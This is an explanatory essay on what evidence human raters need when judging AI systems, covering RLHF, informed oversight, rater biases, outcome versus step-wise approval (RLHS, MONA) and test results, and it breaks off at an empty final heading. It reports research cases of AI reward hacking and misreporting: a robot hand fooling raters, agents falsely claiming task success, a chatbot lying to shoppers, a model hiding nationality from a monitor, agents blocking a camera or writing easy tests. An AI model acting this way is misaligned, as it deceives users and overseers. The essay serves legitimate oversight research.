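# What evidence human raters should see when they judge AI behavior

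## What raters do and what they can be shown

Companies that build AI systems depend on people, called raters, to judge how those systems behave. A rater looks at something an AI did and gives a verdict, which developers use to train or test the AI. Raters almost never see everything that happened. They see only what the developer shows them, which limits how reliable their approval can be.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. Its agents learned from people's choices between short video clips. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to fool the raters by putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters wanted the robot to grasp the object but couldn't judge depth well enough from the video to see that it hadn't. The researchers responded by adding thick white lines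 to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

### From verdict to training signal

The technique behind the robot hand is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran it as a loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. An agent acts, and a person watches two clips of its behavior, each lasting one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. As the agent trains to earn high scores from the reward model, its behavior changes, and the rater sees new clips.

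The reward model saves labor, since an agent may need thousands of hours of practice and having a person score all of it would be too expensive. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work.

The arithmetic is simple. The reward model gives each clip a total score, R₁ and R₂, and the predicted chance that the rater prefers clip 1 is

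P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With equal scores, each option has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two steps for language models. Developers first fit a reward model to people's preferences between outputs. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

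The reward model is trained only on raters' choices, with no measure of true quality, so if raters prefer a hand that seems to be grasping, a well-fitted reward model will give high scores to seeming to grasp. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the hand in front of the camera pushed raters toward the same wrong answer, and collecting more comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced the error. With language models, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples of what unreliable feedback can reward.

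Developers also use verdicts to test systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems relied primarily on human evaluation. People also supervise agents live, where a verdict can stop an action before it takes effect. Nobody can approve every step of a long task, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends approval checkpoints matched to the risk of the action, along with monitoring and review in batches. But according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people often cannot keep up when they watch an agent in real time. A mistaken approval inflates a score in a test, lets a bad action through in live supervision, and in training teaches the model to repeat the action.

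### The informed oversight problem

White lines were enough for the robot hand because the fact raters were missing was in the scene, but sometimes the output doesn't contain the missing fact at all. Paul Christiano, the first author of the RLHF paper above, called this the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer sets an agent's reward but the agent may know things about its own output that the overseer does not.

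Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* retells Christiano's example of plagiarism. An AI has to write an original critical analysis, using a library as source material. The library is so large that the overseer can look at only a small fraction of it before setting the reward. An analysis copied from a book the overseer hasn't read can look as good as an original one, and the finished text may not show how the AI produced it.

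jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, puts the requirement more exactly. Let U(y) be the real value of an output y, and B(y) the reward the overseer gives it. Rewarding the agent works as intended when B(y) is an estimate of U(y) that the agent cannot improve on. If the agent can tell that the overseer will overrate some particular output, then producing that output pays. A smarter overseer does not necessarily escape this. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably arrive at a different solution, and so still cannot tell whether the agent's fragment leads anywhere.

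One response is to leave the overseer uninformed most of the time and penalize the AI heavily on the rare occasions when the overseer learns the truth. Saunders proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If a copied essay earns one point, and checking it against a random sample of books exposes the copying once in a thousand tries, a 1,000-point penalty removes the expected gain from copying. But the overseer has to estimate the chance of detection. Saunders also points out that, under this penalty, an AI may analyze an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because its essay is then less likely to resemble an existing book by accident.

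The other response is to show the overseer more. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an ideal in which overseers could rule out misalignment because they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always endorsed those outputs correctly. Richer evidence helps overseers learn what the AI knew, but endorsing correctly also takes skill, time and attention, and reviewing the extra evidence may use up the time and attention.

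People do seem to need help knowing how an AI did its work. In an experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and judged, from the text alone, whether the AI had actually followed instructions about how to do its work. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 responses in which it had. The task was deliberately hard, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary rating work. It does fit the plagiarism story, although these raters made the opposite error, failing to credit a good process they could not see.

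### Kinds of evidence and where they come from

Evidence here means everything a rater sees or can look up before judging. Who produced it matters a lot, because training gives a model an incentive to shape whatever evidence it controls.

| Evidence | What the rater sees | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The answer, essay, program or finished task | The judged model |
| Later consequences | What happened once someone used the output | The outside world, including users |
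| Test results and sensor readings | Whether a program passes its tests; camera images; the files an agent left behind | Independent software and instruments, if the model cannot alter them |
| Action trace | The agent's commands, clicks, tool results and screenshots | Mixed: logging software keeps the record, but the model chooses the actions and writes the commentary |
| Reasoning trace | The text a model writes for itself before answering | The judged model |
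| AI-made help | Critiques, suggested answers, debates, explanations | Another model, a copy of the judged model, or the judged model itself |

Evidence can be more or less independent of the AI being judged. The camera in the 2017 experiment was independent of the robot, but the robot still learned to move to a position where the camera misled people.

The action trace is the hardest to classify. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, observe that the agent under audit writes part of its own record. Removing its commentary only partly solves this, because the agent also chose the actions that remain. The trace can also omit facts needed to recognize a harm. In their example, an agent emails a slide deck to exactly the group its user named, which looks like routine office work in the trace. But the group includes an outside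 address, which only the membership list would reveal. Setia and colleagues gave AI judges either the trace or access to the state of the environment afterwards. Of 127 real harms on which both returned a verdict, the judge with the trace caught 76 and the judge with the final state caught 99. Both missed 18. People might do better or worse than these AI judges, but they also couldn't detect a harm from the trace if it left no mark there.

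AI-made help exists because some outputs are too long or too difficult for a person to check alone. Google DeepMind's example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. A lawyer would need a very long time to verify it, but a critic model could point out a flaw in a few lines, and the lawyer could quickly decide whether the flaw is real. However, the helper's incentives might lead it to produce convincing explanations in bad faith. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes how this could happen without any scheming. A model might be rewarded for the rater's approval, with a bonus for informative explanations. When an honest explanation would lower the approval, the model would earn more reward by choosing actions that lend themselves to good explanations, or by withholding the explanation.

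Raters can see very different evidence, so a verdict is hard to interpret without knowing what the rater saw. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) therefore classifies evaluators, including its own human labelers, by their access to information. The labelers saw the policy the agent had to follow, the conversation, the agent's tool actions and the facts about which changes it committed. They did not see the correct final state or any automated evaluator's output. The paper does not rank evaluators with different access on one leaderboard, which seems right because judging with the correct answer is a different task from judging without it.

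### What makes feedback good

The obvious measure of a rater is accuracy, the share of their verdicts that are right on a fixed set of outputs whose correctness is known. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance is a wrong output that the rater approves. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which concerns automated checkers, defines the corresponding rate as accepted wrong outputs divided by all wrong outputs. A false alarm is a correct output that the rater marks as wrong, and its rate is the share of correct outputs marked wrong.

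Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 50 right outputs | 45 | 35 |
| Accepts, of 50 wrong outputs | 25 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% |

Suppose two raters each judge 100 outputs, half of them wrong. Rater A judges 45 of the right outputs and 25 of the wrong ones correctly, while rater B judges 35 of each correctly. Both are 70% accurate, but A approves half of the wrong outputs. Their accuracy is equal only because half the outputs are wrong. If 80 were wrong and each rater kept the same error rates, A's accuracy would fall to 58% while B's stayed at 70%.

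AI-made help can also cause over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide this error. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters, some of whom saw three candidate answers from an AI model with a short rationale for each. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But on the questions that the model got wrong when answering alone, where a human check is worth having, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This drop is large but an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because the comparison was observational and the model's solo answer was not always the advice that raters saw.

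A rater's accuracy on a fixed set doesn't establish whether the verdicts are useful for training. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from automated checkers, whose errors researchers can control. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the effect of training with a noisy grader depends on J, the share of right outputs it accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. For rater A that is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and for rater B it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. By this standard they are equally useful for training, though A is more lenient. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that in some code generation experiments false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at equal J. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that its own comparisons don't establish this as a general rule.

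It matters more whether the errors follow a pattern. The formula for J assumes that they fall at random among right outputs and among wrong ones. Models can tolerate a surprising number of random errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies, however, and another model collapsed at 30%. Patterned errors can do much more harm. When a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python", the model learned to produce the trigger, and its success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

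Suppose A's 25 false acceptances come from scattered lapses of attention, while B's 15 are all essays copied from books B never read. B then has a blind spot, a kind of error that a rater cannot detect from the evidence provided, and a model trained on B's verdicts could learn to copy. B's verdicts would be more dangerous to train on than A's, even though B has the lower false acceptance rate.

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still make training extremely slow if it gives almost the same score to everything the AI is likely to produce. Benchmarks can miss such problems. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results after training, and some top-scoring reward models led to poor results when they were built on a different base model from the one being trained.

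A fixed set also doesn't adapt as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated checker that, working without an answer key, accepted 32% of the wrong outputs from a weak generator and 83% of those from a stronger one.

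## The case for judging by results

The finished output is the simplest thing to show a rater, and it is often all the user wanted. Someone who asks for a working spreadsheet rarely cares which menus the agent opened to make it. Outputs are also quick to compare. The contractors who compared clips of the simulated robots needed only a few seconds per verdict. Reading the full record of a long agent run takes much longer, so the same budget pays for far fewer verdicts.

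Judging by results lets an AI find methods that people would not have thought of. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A rater scoring each move would probably have marked it down, and training would have steered the program away from such moves. Scoring only wins and losses would have avoided this.

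A rater who never sees a model's process can't be misled by it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) mostly warn against judging by results, but they accept that it can be appropriate when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A model in training has a similar incentive to deceive its raters.

The case for judging by results assumes that the rater can recognize a good output on sight. That is a fair assumption for a backflip, but a much weaker one for a medical answer or a summary of a report the rater hasn't read.

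### Confidence, length and bold type

The main objection to output-only rating is that raters who can't judge quality directly rely on what is easy to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in each text, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they are harder to spot than refusals.

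The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the text was assertive. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Rated assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, which alone doesn't establish a bias, since good answers may sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own checks suggests that tone changed what raters noticed, though those checks were not a neutral standard. The models are long out of date, but there is little reason to think people have become better at resisting a confident tone.

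Citations can have a similar effect. Arenas are websites where people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for one. Researchers can use the votes to estimate a coefficient for how strongly each feature of an answer is associated with winning. In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers AI systems that search the web, citations that supported the claim beside them had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. Voters apparently noticed the citations without checking what they supported. The influence of surface features varies between sites, however. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.33 on Search Arena, and finds that the number of citations mattered little.

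The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers about 137,000 votes on answers from 116 models in an arena run by the French government. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text than their rivals had 19% better odds of winning, after adjusting for which model wrote them and for other formatting. Adjusting also for length and language reduced this to 11%, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. Even so, adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

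Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and could not show that the style-adjusted one measured capability better. Removing the influence of style can also remove some of the quality, because a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may make a good answer easier to use. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

Human leanings matter more in training, because a reward model can turn a slight one into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, such as length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and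 collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model tended to score answers with them higher (+0.36).

The amplification varied by feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Further training on examples that favor the unpadded answer reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. So developers can fix part of the problem without showing raters anything new, but only for the features they think to check.

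### The result and the agent's report of it

For an agent that works on a computer, "the output" could mean either the files and settings it leaves behind or the closing message in which it reports that it has finished. The message is much quicker to read, but it is very poor evidence.

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, which checks whether each task was really done. The agent's average score was 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4, and it fully completed 290 tasks. But it never declared that it had failed. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. The other seven runs hit the step limit or a content filter.

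Suppose a rater reads only the closing message and believes it. The rater approves 331 runs, of which 267, or 80.7%, were successful. Because 80.3% of all the runs were successful, the closing message adds almost no information. The rater would accept 92% of the successes and 90% of the failures, which gives a J of about 0.02. Even the two imaginary raters in the previous section, who did not perform well, each had a J of 0.4.

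Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. In one failed run, the agent reasoned that it should declare the task infeasible but then reported it as done. A weaker agent attempted the same tasks, and fewer than half of its claims of success were true.

Their own remedy, also called CURA, is a monitor that checks the run for signs of trouble instead of relying on the agent's closing claim. These signs include unusual effort, unexpected changes on the screen and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. At one setting it caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. It did poorly on failures that happened quickly and showed few signs of trouble. The monitor can help people choose which runs to examine, but it misses too many failures to replace checking the result. A rater who wants to judge by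 results has to open the spreadsheet rather than rely on the agent's own summary of the outcome.

### Rating after the consequences

The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so one option is to ask raters for their verdict later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their conversations with chatbots over two weeks, then rated 71 of them again about 44 hours later on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. The study is far too small to establish how often this happens, but it shows the kind of error that an immediate rating can't catch.

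Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned the idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Instead of waiting for real consequences, they simulate them. In their main example, the method works like this:

1. A user who needs a product with a particular feature asks a shopping chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the user can't.
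2. The user buys one of the products or buys nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome, for example that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the user needed.
4. A rater compares two such episodes, including their outcomes, and chooses the better service.
5. The chatbot trains on those choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

Under partial hindsight, the rater learns only some of the facts about the outcome, as a real customer would, while under oracle hindsight the rater learns all of them. For training, Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of human users and raters.

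The argument for the method turns on whose beliefs determine the rating. A rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what the world model believes

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the conversation isn't an input to the world model. This holds even if the world model is somewhat inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

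How far ahead the rater sees does matter. Liang and colleagues prove that, when a rater compares two ways of behaving after seeing N steps of consequences, the error in the estimated difference is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20, and about 0.05 when N is 50. Looking only a few steps ahead therefore guarantees very little if the important consequences come late.

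To measure real benefit, the researchers scored a purchase −1 if it failed to meet the user's need, and scored buying nothing 0. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average benefit to users was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did. Training with partial hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the benefit to +0.18. When the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes, the benefit was still +0.12.

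Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants shopped for a product with a required feature and rated the chatbot immediately after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
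| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are nearly identical, so people who saw only the conversation could hardly tell a misleading chatbot from a useful one. This is good evidence against rating advice by the output alone, but weaker evidence that hindsight is a general solution. The shopping task turns on a fact that can be checked, whether the television has 8K resolution, and showing raters the product table before they judged might have exposed the same lies. Hindsight is harder to replace when nobody has such a table, but a simulator is then also harder to build. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulation.

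### Delay and luck

Using real consequences requires no simulator, but it is slow and intrusive. Gebreegziabher and colleagues obtained second ratings for fewer than half of the 182 conversations they captured. Their software looked for consequences by matching participants' emails to earlier chats, and it asked participants to share their browsing history. Two days is also too short a wait for judging some advice. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, by which time the model that gave it will be obsolete. Some mistakes are also too harmful to allow for the sake of a better rating.

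A sensible decision can also turn out badly through bad luck, and people tend to blame the decision. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. They described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

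Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations depending on who made the decision. It appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count, so telling raters to ignore luck may not be enough.

How much this matters for training depends on what the rater already knows. Baron and Hershey gave their students all the relevant information that the physician had, so the outcome added no legitimate evidence. But the chatbot had information about the products' features that the shoppers lacked, so learning that a television didn't have 8K resolution gave them evidence that the chatbot had lied. Raters of AI often lack information that the AI has, as the shoppers did.

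Ordinary luck should also average out over many verdicts, but rare disasters are more of a problem. If an agent takes a shortcut with a 1% chance of deleting a customer's data, there is about a 37% chance that 100 raters will all see nothing go wrong. Training would then favor the shortcut, even if every rater would have objected to the risk.

### Approving each step without seeing the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, take nearly the opposite view from Liang and colleagues, and want an overseer to judge each step by how useful it looks in advance, without seeing what it leads to. They worry that an agent with a long task can use its early steps to make later ones score well. They call this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through several steps, none of which would have been enough alone.

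Their method is called MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximize

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …

so an action gets credit for every later reward it makes possible. MONA chooses the action to maximize

r_i + A_i

where A_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. An action that sets up a later trick earns nothing extra unless the overseer can see a good reason for it.

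The researchers tested MONA in three environments, using the same feedback for MONA and ordinary training. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The feedback on the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, which made the program easy to write. This model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

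In another environment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Another AI checked the rewrites for mentions of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it treated a Welsh applicant's finances favorably but described an English applicant with identical finances as needing "careful consideration". The monitor caught almost none of this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions.

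The last environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of a model finish each case and used the result to score the rewrite. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone. They cite this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including RLHS, and argue that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer.

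The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. The shopping chatbot lied in a single step, and an overseer who believed the lie would have approved it. MONA doesn't protect against that, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the loan task, the measure of success rewarded discrimination, so a rater shown the outcome would have learned that the decision was "correct". Hindsight helps when the outcome captures what people care about and the AI can't tamper with it, and approval in advance helps when a person can recognize a bad step without seeing its outcome.

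MONA gives up some performance almost by definition, since it doesn't train for the total reward. Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because its value surprised everyone who might have approved it. The overseer also has to divide the task into steps small enough to judge. MONA doesn't stop a programming agent from cheating within a single step by hard-coding the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues meant the method for much more capable systems, whose plans people might be unable to check, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

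It's also unclear how well the method works with realistic approval. In the Camera Dropbox experiments, approval came from a known good strategy, sometimes with random noise added. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released results for a neural-network agent, which cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with ideal approval. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a model that had learned to approve from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might recover the lost performance or bring back the cheating.

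## The case for test results, program runs and sensor readings

A model's description of a program it wrote may be wrong. Running the program gives the rater evidence that doesn't depend on the description. Tests that the model can't edit do the same, and so does a camera pointed at a robot. A model can get a better verdict from this kind of evidence only by changing what happens, or at least what the instruments record.

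Such evidence also saves raters effort. A rater who has only the source code must trace it line by line to work out what the program does. This is slow and unreliable even for programmers, and impossible for the many people who could judge a website but can't read its code.

### Voting on programs that run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site where users compare AI-written programs by running them. A user asks for a program, such as a photo gallery website, and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both programs in isolated environments and shows the results side by side. The user can click through the pages or edit the code and run it again, then votes for one program, for a tie or for "both bad". The site shows neither result until both are ready, so a faster model doesn't win votes for its speed.

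Over five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations involving ten models. Zhuo and colleagues kept only those with at least two exchanges and a program run, which left 4,731 votes. In their gallery example, both programs look reasonable as source code, but only one produces a good grid of images.

The example shows what running a program can reveal, but not how often it changes people's minds. Zhuo and colleagues cite studies going back to 1990 to support the claim that people often misjudge code they haven't run. They didn't test this by asking people to vote on the same programs from the code alone. They made that comparison only with AI judges, in a benchmark called BigCodeReward. The judges predict the human votes, first from the conversation and code, and then with logs and screenshots from the running programs added. They choose between three options: A is better, B is better,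 or neither. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the 15 judges.

| AI judge | Without execution results | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

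Execution results helped 13 of the 15 judges, by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The gains were especially large for programs that draw diagrams, where the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4% to 76.5%. A diagram is easier to judge by looking at it than by reading the code that draws it. The two InternVL3 models got much worse, apparently because they handled the added images and logs badly.

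"Accuracy" here means agreement with people who voted after running the programs. A judge that sees what the voters saw should agree with them more often, even when they were wrong. If people preferred a polished page that exposed its users' passwords, a screenshot would make an AI judge more likely to make the same mistake. So the benchmark is good evidence that running a program changes verdicts, but weaker evidence that it makes them more correct.

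### When checking is cheap

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a controlled experiment in which 17 participants, mostly students, judged AI-written solutions to two Python problems. Eight used an editor that showed the values of variables beside each line and updated them as the participant typed. The other nine had a Run button and could add print statements. Both groups could run the code, but the second had to do much more work to see what happened inside it.

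Each of the two problems came with five suggested programs and a ten-minute limit. One asked for the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, with ties going to the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of its suggestions was correct. The other asked for statistics from a table about dogs, and two of its suggestions were correct.

Participants failed to reach a correct judgment six times, always in the group without live values. Three accepted a wrong program for the letter-pair problem, and three ran out of time on the table problem while still working out which suggestions were right. One person who accepted a wrong program had relied on a code comment that falsely claimed the program resolved ties alphabetically. Five of the eight participants with live values discovered the error by noticing on the display that several pairs had the same count.

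With so few participants, this is only suggestive. On each problem, three failures out of nine against none out of eight gives a p-value of 0.206, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. The evidence about effort is stronger, at least on the table problem, where the typical participant with live values spent 14% of the time in the panel listing the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others, and reported less mental demand and much less frustration. There were no such reductions on the letter-pair problem, perhaps because more people in the live group had noticed the bug and were struggling to fix it.

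The AI models behind these suggestions are obsolete and the programs were tiny, but the mistakes participants made without live values are familiar. On the letter-pair problem, one participant never ran the code, and two tried only one suggestion on one input. On the table problem, one of those two ran all five suggestions but lost track of which had looked promising. Developers can't assume that raters who are given a Run button will use it well.

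### What passing tests leave out

Tests automate the checking by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones, so the rater sees only a pass or a fail. Their obvious weakness is that a faulty program can pass if the inputs are poorly chosen. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both of its tests because it returns 2 for 1 + 1 and 4 for 2 + 2.

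Professional test suites are far more thorough than that, but they leave gaps too. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has compared tests with human review twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Its solutions passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches, or proposed changes to the code, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

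One of the four patches that passed still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses such as hard-to-maintain code. METR estimated that repairing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on the original tasks, so the agent had done useful work, but less than the test results suggested.

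Four passing patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a much larger comparison. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

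The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections of AI patches must also reflect strictness or differences of opinion. METR corrected for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. The corrected rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

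Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which are failures that tests are meant to catch. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Whether bad style should count depends on what the rater is judging, but someone who has to maintain the code for years will care about it. The maintainers knew the patches had passed automated tests, so their rejections show what people can still find by reading the code.

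The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models might do better. The agents also couldn't revise their patches after feedback, the way a human developer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, but it does limit what a rater can conclude from a passing test.

Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that this can happen because developers often write tests to validate one particular change. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests, so other test suites may be worse. A test suite can also pass a patch that changes documented behavior if none of the tests covers that behavior.

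This assumes that the model has no control over the tests. In the MONA experiments, a model that wrote its own tests learned to make them easy. METR's 2025 agent couldn't see the tests, but in several runs it found the human developers' solution on GitHub, and METR had to discard those runs. That solution would pass every test and might be excellent code, but submitting it wouldn't show whether the agent could solve the problem itself.

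### What a camera leaves out

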